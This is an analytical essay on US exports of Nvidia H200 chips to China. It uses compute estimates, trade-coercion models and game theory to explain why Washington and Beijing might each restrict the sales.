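Suppose Nvidia earns a profit of $10,000 on a chip, and the chip does $15,000 worth of harm to American security. Nvidia will want to sell, because it gets the whole profit and bears almost none of the harm, but the United States as a whole loses $5,000. The standard remedy is a tax equal to the harm, so that the seller goes ahead only when its profit exceeds the harm. Washington's 25 per cent share of H200 revenue looks a little like such a tax, but it depends on the chip's price, which may have little to do with the harm.

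A cap on quantity makes more sense if each extra chip does more harm than the one before. Ten thousand chips would hardly change what Chinese developers can do, while a few million might let them build data centres as large as the biggest American ones. A government that saw it this way would allow sales until the harm from one more chip outweighed the revenue.

### How much would H200s add?

The *AI Chip Owners* database, from the research group Epoch AI, measures compute in H100-equivalents. A chip's value is its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. The H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it matches the H100's arithmetic speed and improves only on its memory. Running models depends heavily on memory, so the measure understates how useful the H200 is for that purpose.

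Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute there and 3 per cent of the world's. These figures imply totals of about 2 million for China and 22 million for the world. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, which would have been about 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The Chinese total is uncertain because smuggling is hard to observe. Epoch's range for smuggled chips, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, implies a Chinese total between about 1.6 and 2.9 million. That total also excludes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

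Washington has been willing to license a large addition to this stock. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that exporters had asked to send (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026). Few arrived at first, and in July Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

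The table counts every chip as one H100-equivalent and compares possible sales with the stocks at the end of 2025.

| Chips sold | Where the number comes from | Increase in China's compute | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | | 8 to 1 |
| 20,000 | ByteDance's and Tencent's first deliveries | 1% | 7.9 to 1 |
| 200,000 | upper end of Beijing's likely approvals in July | 10% | 7.3 to 1 |
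| 600,000 | stock in Hong Kong in November | 30% | 6.2 to 1 |
| 880,000 | American licences up to May | 44% | 5.6 to 1 |
| 3 million | close to everything exporters asked for | 150% | 3.2 to 1 |

The small batches of chips that Beijing has let in add almost nothing to China's compute, but full approval of the exporters' requests would have more than doubled it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, points out that 3 million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

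The table exaggerates the effect on the American lead because it leaves out 2026. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship chips equivalent to 23 million H100s this year, more than the whole world had when the year began. At that rate, Nvidia ships the equivalent of the entire stock in Hong Kong in about ten days. If American security depends on the ratio between the two countries' compute, the United States can sell many H200s and still pull further ahead. If it depends on whether China has enough compute for a particular purpose, such as developing AI that can break into American power grids, a larger American total doesn't help much. Washington caps exports relative to American sales, which fits a concern with the ratio.

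The concentration of chips matters too, because training a large model requires many of them at one site or at closely linked sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7 per cent of the compute at the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A company that gathered 200,000 H200s in one place would have two and a half times the compute at Horinger.

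How much harm the chips would do also depends on who uses them. All four buyers the House committee named (Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD) are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though Inquisitr reported that the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after they had received their licences. Being on the list is weak evidence of how a company would use a particular chip, since a company like Tencent also has many games and chat services to run.

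Critics of the sales worry at least as much about commercial competition. An Asia Society commentary argues that Chinese companies already build good models and are mainly short of chips to serve them to customers worldwide. When Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, released a new model in December 2025, demand overwhelmed its servers, and it had to cap new daily subscriptions to its coding product at a fifth of the previous number. H200s would relieve such shortages even though they are no longer Nvidia's best chips. American companies would lose customers, but it is debatable whether that is a security externality, since it harms American security only if foreign reliance on Chinese AI gives Beijing political influence.

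### Why relying on a supplier is risky

The buyer's worry has a longer history. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman examined how Nazi Germany had used trade to gain influence over smaller countries in south-eastern Europe. He argued that trade brings power in two ways. Imports give a country goods it can use in war, which is the "supply effect". And a country that can stop the trade has influence over any partner that would struggle to replace it, which is the "influence effect". If the United States sells H200s to China, the supply effect benefits China and the influence effect benefits the United States, so each government has a reason to refuse the sale.

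The influence effect is strongest when a country gains a lot from the trade and would need a long time to find another supplier. Hirschman proposed a measure of how concentrated a country's trade is. Economists still use a version of it, which squares each partner's share of the trade and adds the results. The score is 1 for a single supplier, 0.5 for two equal suppliers, and 0.1 for ten equal suppliers.

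The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended Hirschman's argument in 2019 with the idea of "weaponized interdependence". Hirschman had mostly considered pairs of countries, but much of the modern economy runs through networks in which a few hubs handle most of the traffic. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out of it (the "chokepoint effect"). SWIFT, the system that carries payment messages between banks, has been used in both ways. American investigators used its records to trace terrorist funds, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

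The supply chain for AI chips also has hubs. Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with American equipment and software, so Washington can stop a sale even when the chip has never been on American soil. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain as the United States.

### A model in which the buyer bans the import

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out what a country should do if it expects this kind of pressure, a question that neither Hirschman nor Farrell and Newman answered. In the model's basic version, the best defence is to stop buying altogether.

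The model has one powerful country, the *hegemon*, and many others. The hegemon sells an input that foreign firms need. In the basic version this is a financial service such as a payment system, but the mechanism also applies to other industries with economies of scale. Each foreign country has a domestic alternative too, and its firms can mix the two. Both inputs get better with use. The hegemon's improves as firms around the world adopt it, and the domestic one improves as local firms adopt it. Events then happen in this order:

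1. Each government decides how heavily to tax or subsidise the two inputs at home. It cannot change these policies later.
2. The hegemon makes every foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer. To keep the input, the firm must pay a sum T and may also have to use less of the domestic alternative.
3. Each firm accepts or refuses. If it accepts, it earns V − T, where V is its profit with both inputs. If it refuses, it loses the hegemon's input and earns V°, its profit with the domestic alternative alone.
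4. The firms produce and sell their goods.

A firm accepts as long as V − T is at least V°, so the hegemon raises T to V − V°. That leaves the firm with V°, the same as if it had refused. Making the domestic alternative worse lowers V° and lets the hegemon raise T further, so the hegemon steers firms away from that alternative.

At the first step, a government can foresee that the hegemon will take any gain from raising V. It can help its firms only by raising V°, which means improving the domestic alternative. Every purchase of the hegemon's input takes business away from that alternative, so the best policy is to ban the hegemon's input and subsidise the domestic one. The right subsidy is ξ/(1 + ξ) of the price, where ξ measures how much the domestic input improves with use. If ξ is 0.25, for example, the government should pay a fifth of the price.

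When every government does this, the world splits into separate national systems, and each country is worse off than it would have been with no coercion and no defences against it. The ban is still rational for each government, given what it expects the hegemon to do.

The result depends on the hegemon taking everything it can. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Chinese companies earn 100 using both American and Chinese chips. If Washington cut them off, they would earn only 40, because Chinese chipmakers would have had few orders and little practice. If Beijing banned American chips from the start, the extra orders would improve Chinese chips and the companies would earn 60.

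If Washington took the whole difference, the companies would keep only 40, so the ban, which would leave them with 60, would be better. If Washington took a share *d* of the difference, the companies would keep 100 − 60*d*, and the ban would be better only if *d* were more than two-thirds. The calculation is the same if *d* is the chance that Washington cuts off the supply, so with these numbers Beijing would have to be very distrustful to refuse the chips. But if a ban improved Chinese chips enough for the companies to earn 80, it would be worthwhile once *d* passed one-third. China's decision therefore depends on how likely it thinks American pressure is and how much its own chips would improve if its companies had to use them.

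### How well does the model fit chips?

Parts of the model fit this case closely. The American government has no legal power to order Alibaba to screen its customers, so the January rule makes screening a condition of supply, much as the hegemon sets conditions in the second step. The 25 per cent fee resembles the sum T, although Nvidia pays it and may not be able to pass it on to buyers.

The hegemon's wish to keep foreign firms away from domestic alternatives also appears in the case for the H200 sales. Wang and Delach explain that Jensen Huang and David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, defended the sales partly by arguing that Chinese companies would build on American technology and come to depend on it. That prospect of dependence also gave Beijing a reason to refuse the chips.

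However, a bank cut off from a payment system loses the service immediately, while an H200 keeps working for years after the supplier stops selling. A cut-off would stop China from getting more chips and, over time, deprive it of repairs and software updates. Because the chips it already has would keep working, the threat of a cut-off is weaker, and China has a reason to buy as many as possible while it can. This also explains why Chinese officials care so much about hidden off switches, since if Washington could disable a chip remotely, its owner would be as exposed as the bank.

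Clayton and colleagues call full separation an extreme outcome. In the general version of their model, countries reduce their use of the hegemon's input but do not always abandon it. They also find that a supplier's power rises steeply as it approaches complete control of a market. A hegemon whose share falls from 95 to 85 per cent loses a lot of power, because the other suppliers are then large enough for buyers to fall back on. This gives China a reason to limit American chips rather than ban them, since the remaining imports do less harm if domestic chipmakers have enough business to survive and improve.

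### The Chinese debate over the H200

Wang and Delach found the same considerations, stated more concretely, in Chinese state media and policy commentary. Supporters of buying stress speed. A *People's Daily* interview in July 2025 acknowledged that the Nvidia chip then available to China was inadequate for training models with a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). *Securities Times* reported that chips like the H100 and H200 were still preferred for heavy training work.

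Opponents mainly fear depending on the United States again. In December 2025, just after Trump approved the H200, *Economic Daily* argued that temporarily loosening the rules could not undo the distrust that erratic American policy had created. Chinese firms would still have to worry about the next interruption. Companies that had built their systems around the H20 had already been left exposed when it was banned.

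A second objection is that imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers just when they most need them. Chipmakers learn from large orders because customers find faults for engineers to fix, and software developers begin to write for the new chip. *Economic Daily* noted that domestic AI chips were already on official procurement lists. The commentary also presents these chips as part of a larger effort that includes chip architecture, manufacturing and software tools. Beijing has been subsidising its chip industry with as much as $70 billion.

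Another reason to refuse is the fear of backdoors, which Chinese regulators had raised over the H20. A chip that Washington could track or shut down would combine Farrell and Newman's two effects. Nvidia's denial did not end the fear, which has some basis in American policy. According to the Asia Society commentary, the House Foreign Affairs Committee has advanced a Chip Security Act that would require location verification for exported chips to stop smuggling. Knowing whether a chip is in Singapore or Shenzhen would help Washington catch smugglers, but a Chinese security official would object to a chip that Washington could locate.

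The last objection is that buying Nvidia chips ties companies to CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming them. Most AI developers have written their code for CUDA, and moving it to another system, such as Huawei's CANN, takes time and money. Each year of buying Nvidia chips adds to the code that a company would later have to move. A *People's Daily* interview warned that Nvidia uses CUDA to lock in its customers, and business newspapers also pointed to the cost of switching. This may be the most durable form of dependence, because a company can stockpile chips in case supply is cut off, but doing so ties it more closely to the software.

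Each of the four objections would justify a different policy. If Beijing were mainly worried about hidden functions, it would keep American chips out of government and military systems but let companies that run video apps buy them freely. If it were mainly worried about lock-in, it would restrict their use in training and development, where programmers write most of the new code. Yet in July 2026 Beijing planned to allow H200s for training and steered companies towards Chinese chips for inference. That choice makes more sense if the aim is to protect domestic chipmakers, whose products are better suited to inference than to training.

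Beijing's treatment of chips held abroad also suggests that it wants to protect domestic chipmakers, not only reduce dependence. The Financial Times reported that officials wanted companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland to help domestic chipmakers (cited by Reuters in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). But a Chinese company that runs Nvidia chips in Malaysia depends on American goodwill and on CUDA as much as it would at home, as November's rule on renting chips showed. A government concerned only with dependence would have discouraged offshore purchases too. Beijing may have judged that its companies needed the compute and that offshore chips were less of a threat to domestic chipmakers.

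### The companies want more chips than the government does

Chinese companies have been much keener on the H200 than their government has. In July 2026, Beijing was considering a quota of about 200,000 chips, less than half of what Chinese firms had requested (Zafar, 2026, *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*). Companies had to explain why they needed an Nvidia chip when they could buy a Chinese one (Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*).

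The model of Clayton and colleagues explains this disagreement without assuming that either side is foolish. Each firm in the model takes the quality of domestic chips as given, because its own orders are too small to change it. If ByteDance buys Huawei chips and reports their faults, every other Chinese user, including Alibaba, benefits from the improvements, but ByteDance has to work with a worse chip. So each company waits for the others to go first, and only the government considers the benefit to all of them. Nvidia is in a similar position, because it earns the profit on a sale while any harm to security falls on the whole country. Both governments therefore restrict trades that their own companies want to make.

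Alibaba and Beijing partly agree. A cut-off would hurt Alibaba badly, so it has its own reasons to prepare for one. Early in 2026, while the H200 was stuck in reviews, it released its own chip for training and inference, the Zhenwu 810E. But Alibaba still wants more American chips in the mix than Beijing does, partly because it has to compete with rivals this year, while the government can plan for the next decade.

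Beijing's position has also changed with the shortage. Analysts described the July quota to Feng as a middle way that would "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while domestic chipmakers caught up. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai export-control lawyer, thought domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap in the near term. Liu reports in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* that Beijing later signalled some companies could buy Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards because they were struggling to run their chatbots and agents. These repeated exceptions suggest that Beijing has not settled on refusing American chips. It seems to be weighing the risks of dependence against the harm from the shortage, and letting in more chips as the shortage gets worse.

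### Do the American controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Opponents of the controls say they backfire. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei, which uses the revenue and experience to make better chips. Eventually China no longer needs American chips, and the United States loses both sales and influence. If this is right, selling H200s harms American security less than the added compute alone would, because it also slows a future competitor.

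Epoch AI's estimates show Huawei growing quickly from a low base:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Compute of the 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei nearly doubled its output in a year, but in 2026 it will still produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia. Its best chip, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic about half as fast as the H100. Huawei makes up for some of this by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. The gap is probably wider in practice, because Nvidia's software leaves its chips idle less of the time.

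The weakness begins with manufacturing. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre with its best mass-production process, while TSMC will fit about 224 million on Nvidia's Rubin chips. American controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese replacements until after 2030. According to the Asia Society commentary, SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent and yields only about a third as many working chips.

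For now, memory is an even tighter limit. The best AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Chinese companies have only begun to make it in quantity. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 use slower memory, and about a third use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier. Only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The stockpile is likely to run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

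These limits matter for the backfire argument because the American controls affect China's chip industry in two opposite ways. The ban on selling finished chips sends customers to Huawei, while the restrictions on machines and memory keep Huawei from making enough chips for them. While memory is short, more orders can raise Huawei's prices and profits but can't increase its output much. Importing H200s would therefore hardly reduce Huawei's sales at present, which weakens both the American case for selling them to hold Huawei back and the Chinese case for refusing them to protect Huawei.

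Orders matter more over a longer period, because profits pay for new factories and customers who have to use Chinese chips write software for them. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, by the AI model-hosting company Hugging Face, describes Chinese chips as already running popular models and starting to train them. There is also statistical evidence that Chinese developers are adapting. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often developers made their own copies of open-source language-model projects around major American policy events, including new export controls. Weekly copying rose by 0.143 per project among projects linked to China and by 0.012 among American ones. Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need less compute after the 2022 controls.

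That study is about models and software, so it provides little evidence on whether the controls produced better chips. Jin and colleagues also present their result as an association, and other things changed over the same period, including the worldwide boom in language models after ChatGPT. The controls may well have encouraged Chinese developers to get more out of the chips they have, but that doesn't improve Huawei's factories.

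Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. It has been doing so since 2014, eight years before the first broad American controls on AI chips, and has spent hundreds of billions of dollars, some of it lost to waste and fraud. Beijing's refusal of the H20 and its limits on the H200 partly support this argument. But by then Chinese officials had seen Washington withdraw chips without warning, so the controls may have caused their distrust. Nobody can observe what China would have done if American chips had always been available.

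The reply is more convincing about the Chinese state than about Chinese companies. The state wanted domestic chips long before 2022, but the companies kept buying from Nvidia because its products were better. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them. The controls pushed those companies towards Huawei and other domestic suppliers sooner than they would have chosen. The Asia Society commentary accepts this but considers it a success, because the companies had to use worse chips while AI was growing explosively. Critics of the controls object that the switch gave Huawei the customers it had always lacked.

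The disagreement is largely about timing. Until about 2028, refusing to sell almost certainly leaves China with less compute, because Huawei can't make up for the missing chips. The effect after that is harder to predict. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to supply 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. It still expects Nvidia's chips to be three to four years ahead until at least 2030. Huawei's main hope of catching up is to stack layers of processor circuitry on top of one another, and the first AI chip built that way is due in 2030. If Huawei succeeds, and if orders from companies that couldn't buy Nvidia chips paid for much of the work, the controls will have helped create a competitor. An American official who thinks the next three years will decide the AI competition can accept that risk, but one who expects it to last decades has more reason to keep selling.

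## If both governments block the same chip, must one of them be mistaken?

People who argue about chip sales often treat one government's reaction as evidence of what the other should do. On 12 December 2025, four days after President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, David Sacks told Bloomberg that China was rejecting the chip. He said Washington had meant to take customers from Huawei by selling China older chips, and "the Chinese government has figured that out" (TTNews' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*). He had defended H20 sales on the same grounds in July (Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs*, 2025). On his account, Beijing refused the H200 because the sales would benefit the United States.

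The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, reasoned similarly about the H20. The US government cleared that chip for sale to China in August 2025, and in September Beijing told companies not to buy from Nvidia. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* concludes that the earlier American ban had achieved "exactly what China wanted", and gives this as a reason to sell.

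Opponents of the sales made the same kind of argument in reverse, reasoning that if Beijing was delighted, the sale must be bad for America. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that China's leaders "can't believe their luck", and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) quoted him in criticising the decision. A month later Chinese customs told its agents not to let the H200 in, which by the same reasoning should have reassured opponents. But Yang (2025) had already cited China's drive for self-reliance as a reason for a total American export ban, while Sacks and ITIF cited it as a reason to sell.

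### When the inference works

Suppose a sale changes the American payoff by *u* and the Chinese payoff by *v*, compared with no sale. Washington gains by blocking the sale only if *u* is negative, and Beijing only if *v* is negative. In a zero-sum game *u* + *v* = 0, so *u* and *v* can't both be negative. So if both governments block the sale, at least one of them gains nothing by doing so.

Under the zero-sum assumption, the same algebra justifies the inference that Sacks and ITIF invite. If Beijing is right to refuse, *v* is negative, so *u* is positive and Washington should sell. Without that assumption, *u* could be positive, negative or zero. Sacks may be right about why Beijing refused, but whether Washington should sell depends on how the sale would affect the United States.

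The assumption is easy to miss because it holds for part of the competition. Nvidia and Huawei compete for shares of one market, and Sacks described the wider competition in similar terms: "I want the US to win this AI race" (Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025)). Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, largely agreed with Sacks about Beijing's motive. He told ChinaTalk in December 2025 that Beijing was restricting the H200 to keep up demand for Huawei's chips. He still called the sales a disaster because he thought the chips would strengthen China's military and intelligence services, so he and Sacks could both be right about Huawei and still disagree about *u*.

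The inference that one government must be mistaken is valid only in a zero-sum game, where a rival's statements are also least informative. If Washington sold whatever chips Beijing complained about, Beijing would complain about the chips it wanted. Only actions that involved a sacrifice would be informative. Beijing's refusal was such an action, because it kept Chinese companies from getting computing power they badly wanted.

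The proof assumes that the total is fixed, that the two governments agree about the facts, and that each block has an effect. If any of these assumptions fails, both governments can block the same chip without either making a mistake.

### The sale harms both countries

The simplest case is a sale with *u* = −3 and *v* = −2. Nvidia might gain 1 in profit while the chips harm American security by 4. Chinese companies might gain 2 from the extra compute while China loses 4 through dependence on an unreliable supplier and lost orders for its own chipmakers. Each government would be right to block this sale, even if the other allowed it.

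The same chip could make China more dangerous and also leave it worse off, for example by improving its military software in 2028 but weakening its chip industry by 2035. The harm to the United States depends on what Chinese forces and AI developers can do with the chips, while the harm to China depends on what happens to Huawei's business and to future supplies.

These numbers don't include how much each government values the other's losses. If each subtracts *r* times the rival's change from its own, as in the formula for relative gains, the American payoff becomes −3 + 2*r* and the Chinese payoff becomes −2 + 3*r*.

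| Weight on the rival's result | American payoff | Chinese payoff | Who blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | −3 | −2 | both |
| r = 0.5 | −2 | −0.5 | both |
| r = 0.8 | −1.4 | 0.4 | only the US |
| r = 1 | −1 | 1 | only the US |

China blocks the sale only if *r* is below two-thirds. Above that, it would accept a loss of 2 to inflict a loss of 3 on the United States. In general, both governments block a harmful sale only if the smaller loss divided by the larger is more than *r*. At *r* = 0.9, the smaller loss would have to be more than 90% of the larger.

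Two governments that both refuse a sale because it would harm them are acting less like zero-sum rivals than they appear to be. A truly zero-sum rival would accept a loss whenever the other side lost more.

### The governments expect different futures

Even if one government's gain always equals the other's loss, both can expect to lose from a chip sale because they disagree about what will happen. Suppose the result depends on when AI matches or exceeds people at most tasks. If that happens soon, the chips China already has will matter most. If it happens late, the sale will mainly have kept Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia and held Huawei back.

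| | Advanced AI comes soon | Advanced AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| **American payoff from the sale** | −6 | +4 |
| **Chinese payoff from the sale** | +6 | −4 |

If Washington puts the chance of "soon" at 0.6, it expects 0.6 × (−6) + 0.4 × 4 = −2. If Beijing puts it at 0.2, it expects 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × (−4) = −2. Each expects to lose 2, so both block the sale. Washington blocks whenever its probability is above 0.4 and Beijing whenever its own is below 0.4, so they would also both block the sale at probabilities of 0.45 and 0.35, respectively. If the original probabilities were swapped, both would expect to gain 2 and would allow the sale.

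Both governments can be reasonable in blocking the chip, even though one of the decisions will turn out badly. If advanced AI comes soon, Beijing will have turned down a gain of 6, and if it comes late, Washington will have turned down a gain of 4.

The governments might hold different probabilities because they have different information. American officials may have seen unreleased models, and Chinese officials know things about their own laboratories that Washington doesn't. However, *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that two people with the same *prior* must hold equal probabilities if their current probabilities are *common knowledge*, even when their private information differs. Their prior is the probabilities they would give before receiving any private information. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that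 the other knows that, and so on without end.

Aumann illustrates this with a coin whose bias is unknown. Two people each toss it once in private. The one who gets heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds, and the one who gets tails puts it at one-third. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one-half. With more tosses, they may have to exchange new estimates several times, but they end up agreeing.

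If Washington and Beijing had the same prior, Beijing would respond to learning that Washington's probability was 0.6 by asking what the Americans had seen and raising its own estimate from 0.2. Washington would lower its estimate for the same reason. If the two estimates stayed at 0.6 and 0.2 after becoming common knowledge, the governments must have started from different priors.

The theorem requires common knowledge, which is more than each side knowing the other's probability. In Aumann's example, two people know each other's probabilities, but these differ, at one-half and one-third, because one person isn't sure that the other knows both. Governments that keep their forecasts secret are even further from common knowledge, so private information could explain an undisclosed disagreement between them.

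### Why a rival's willingness to trade is bad news

*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) applies Aumann's idea to traders who have already made every exchange that benefits everyone, and who agree on how to interpret new evidence. If they then receive private information, it gives them no reason to trade again. Their only motive would be to win a bet, and another trader's willingness to take the other side suggests that the bet is a bad one.

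In their example, two people consider betting a dollar. The first wins if the outcome is A and the second wins if it is B. There are five possible situations, and both people know these probabilities:

| Situation | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

The first person can tell only whether the situation is "1 or 2", "3 or 4", or "5". The second can tell only whether it is "1", "2 or 3", or "4 or 5". Suppose it is 3. The first person knows only that it is 3 or 4 and gives A a two-thirds chance, while the second knows only that it is 2 or 3 and gives B a two-thirds chance, so both would like to bet.

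Now suppose each person considers when the other would accept. The second would refuse in situation 1, where A is much more likely. So if the first sees "1 or 2" and the second accepts, the situation must be 2, where the first will probably lose. The first therefore refuses on seeing "1 or 2". By the same reasoning, the second refuses on seeing "4 or 5". The first, who in fact sees "3 or 4", can work out that the second will accept only in situation 3. The odds there are even, so the apparent advantage is gone and anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will refuse.

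In a zero-sum world, a chip sale would be a bet of this kind. Each government should treat the other's willingness to trade as evidence that the deal may hurt its own side, so both can sensibly refuse even if they start with the same prior. Sacks and Jensen Huang made this inference easy for Beijing by explaining in public how the sales were supposed to help the United States.

Such suspicion differs from the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, in which each government expects to gain 2 by blocking the sale. If that were common knowledge, both would also want to take the opposite bet, one that paid Washington if advanced AI came soon and paid Beijing if it came late. Milgrom and Stokey show that people with the same prior can't knowingly agree on such a bet. Private information alone can therefore lead both governments to refuse a sale, but it can be common knowledge that both expect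 to gain from refusing only if their priors differ.

Scholars have long disagreed about whether having different priors is itself a mistake. The game theorist John Harsanyi held that people who had always received the same information would have no rational basis for different probabilities. Overcoming Bias' *Rationality Requires Common Priors* takes a similar position. On that view, two governments that openly disagreed about AI could not both be fully rational. Morris (2008), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let people have their own preferences but not their own probabilities. Aumann thought that lasting disagreement between people who respect each other might be evidence against Harsanyi's view, but could also come from ordinary biases.

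Harsanyi's position is most convincing when there is a long record to learn from, as with coins or the weather. Nobody has such a record for the arrival of advanced AI, so it is hard to say which prior a reasonable government should start with. Even if Harsanyi was right, his argument would show only that at least one government was mistaken, not which one.

### One government is more patient than the other

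Governments that agree on every forecast can still disagree about how much the distant future matters. Suppose a chip sale shifts 5 points from the United States to China over the next few years, because Chinese developers train better models, and shifts 8 points back about eight years from now, because Huawei lost orders. The sale is zero-sum in each period. If each government gives the later period its own weight *w*, the sale is worth −5 + 8*w* to Washington and 5 − 8*w* to Beijing.

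| Washington's weight on later results | Beijing's weight on later results | American payoff | Chinese payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | +1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | +2.2 | −2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | −1 | −2.2 |

If both governments give the same weight to results eight years away, the payoffs add up to zero and only one government blocks, but if Washington is impatient and Beijing is patient, both block. A weight of 0.5 is equivalent to discounting those results by about 9 per cent a year, and a weight of 0.9 to a little over 1 per cent.

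This explanation is plausible for China, which has worked towards making its own chips since 2014. For the United States, it depends on whether the sales revenue or the harm comes first. Alperovitch complained that Nvidia was thinking about the next quarter and the next year and ignoring a time when China might lead in both chips and models. In that account, the revenue comes early and the harm comes late, so an impatient American government would sell the chips, and impatience would lead it to block them only if the harm came first.

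It is also hard to tell whether officials are impatient or believe advanced AI will arrive soon. An American official who expects it within three years will pay little attention to Huawei's position in 2035, but so will one who cares only about the next election. If AI progress slows, only the first has a reason to change course.

### Governments and companies want different things

ByteDance can want the chips even while the Chinese government refuses them. Sullivan's remark fits Chinese technology companies better than it fits China's leaders. ITIF likewise points to strong demand among Chinese companies, and recommends that Washington use trade talks to get American chipmakers into the market. But that demand doesn't show whether China as a whole gains from buying the chips.

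A government may also weigh domestic interests unequally. Suppose the United States loses 4 from a sale and China gains 4. Within China, internet companies gain 9 and chipmakers lose 5. If Beijing gives the chipmakers' losses double weight, its payoff is 9 − 10 = −1, and it blocks the sale. Washington, whose payoff is −4, blocks it too. The two governments' payoffs add up to −5, even though the two countries' gains and losses add up to zero.

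Whether Beijing is making a mistake depends on why it counts the chipmakers twice. If their growth brings benefits that the simple total leaves out, such as security against a future cut-off, the sale was worth less than 4 to China. If it does so only because Huawei has more influence than ByteDance, Beijing is serving one industry at the country's expense.

American policy has the same ambiguity. Bloomberg's analysts estimated that the H200 could bring in $10 billion a year from China if Beijing accepted it. The US government's 25 per cent share would be $2.5 billion. Nvidia would keep most of the money, while some of the disadvantages would fall on others. Alperovitch said that large American chip buyers were backing a bill, the GAIN Act, to put domestic customers ahead of Chinese ones. He also said that most of the administration opposed the H200 decision, and that Huang had won it by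 lobbying Trump almost daily. Alperovitch is a fierce critic of the decision and so not neutral, but the split in Washington is real. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) describes Senate proposals that would let Congress review licences for advanced chips going to China.

Domestic politics can influence both governments' decisions, so a US licence is weak evidence that a sale benefits the United States as a whole, and a Chinese refusal is weak evidence that the sale harms China as a whole.

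### A sale needs two consents

Both governments can even block a sale that would benefit both of them. In this example each would gain 2:

| | China lets its companies buy | China refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **US allows the sale** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **US blocks the sale** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

As in the zero-sum version of this game, mutual blocking is a Nash equilibrium whatever the payoffs in the top left cell, because neither government can make the sale happen on its own. Two simultaneous bans alone are therefore not evidence that the sale would be good or bad for either country.

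With these numbers, mutual blocking is a fragile equilibrium. Washington can't lose by allowing the sale and might gain 2, so even a small chance that Beijing will agree justifies allowing it. The same is true for Beijing. Mutual blocking lasts longer if a rejected offer leaves the government that made it worse off. Brookings notes that the Trump administration took substantial criticism at home for approving the H200, and then Chinese companies didn't buy it. If a rejected offer lowers Washington's payoff by 1, allowing the sale makes sense only when the chance that Beijing will accept is above one-third. If each government doubts that the other will agree, they could keep blocking a sale that both want.

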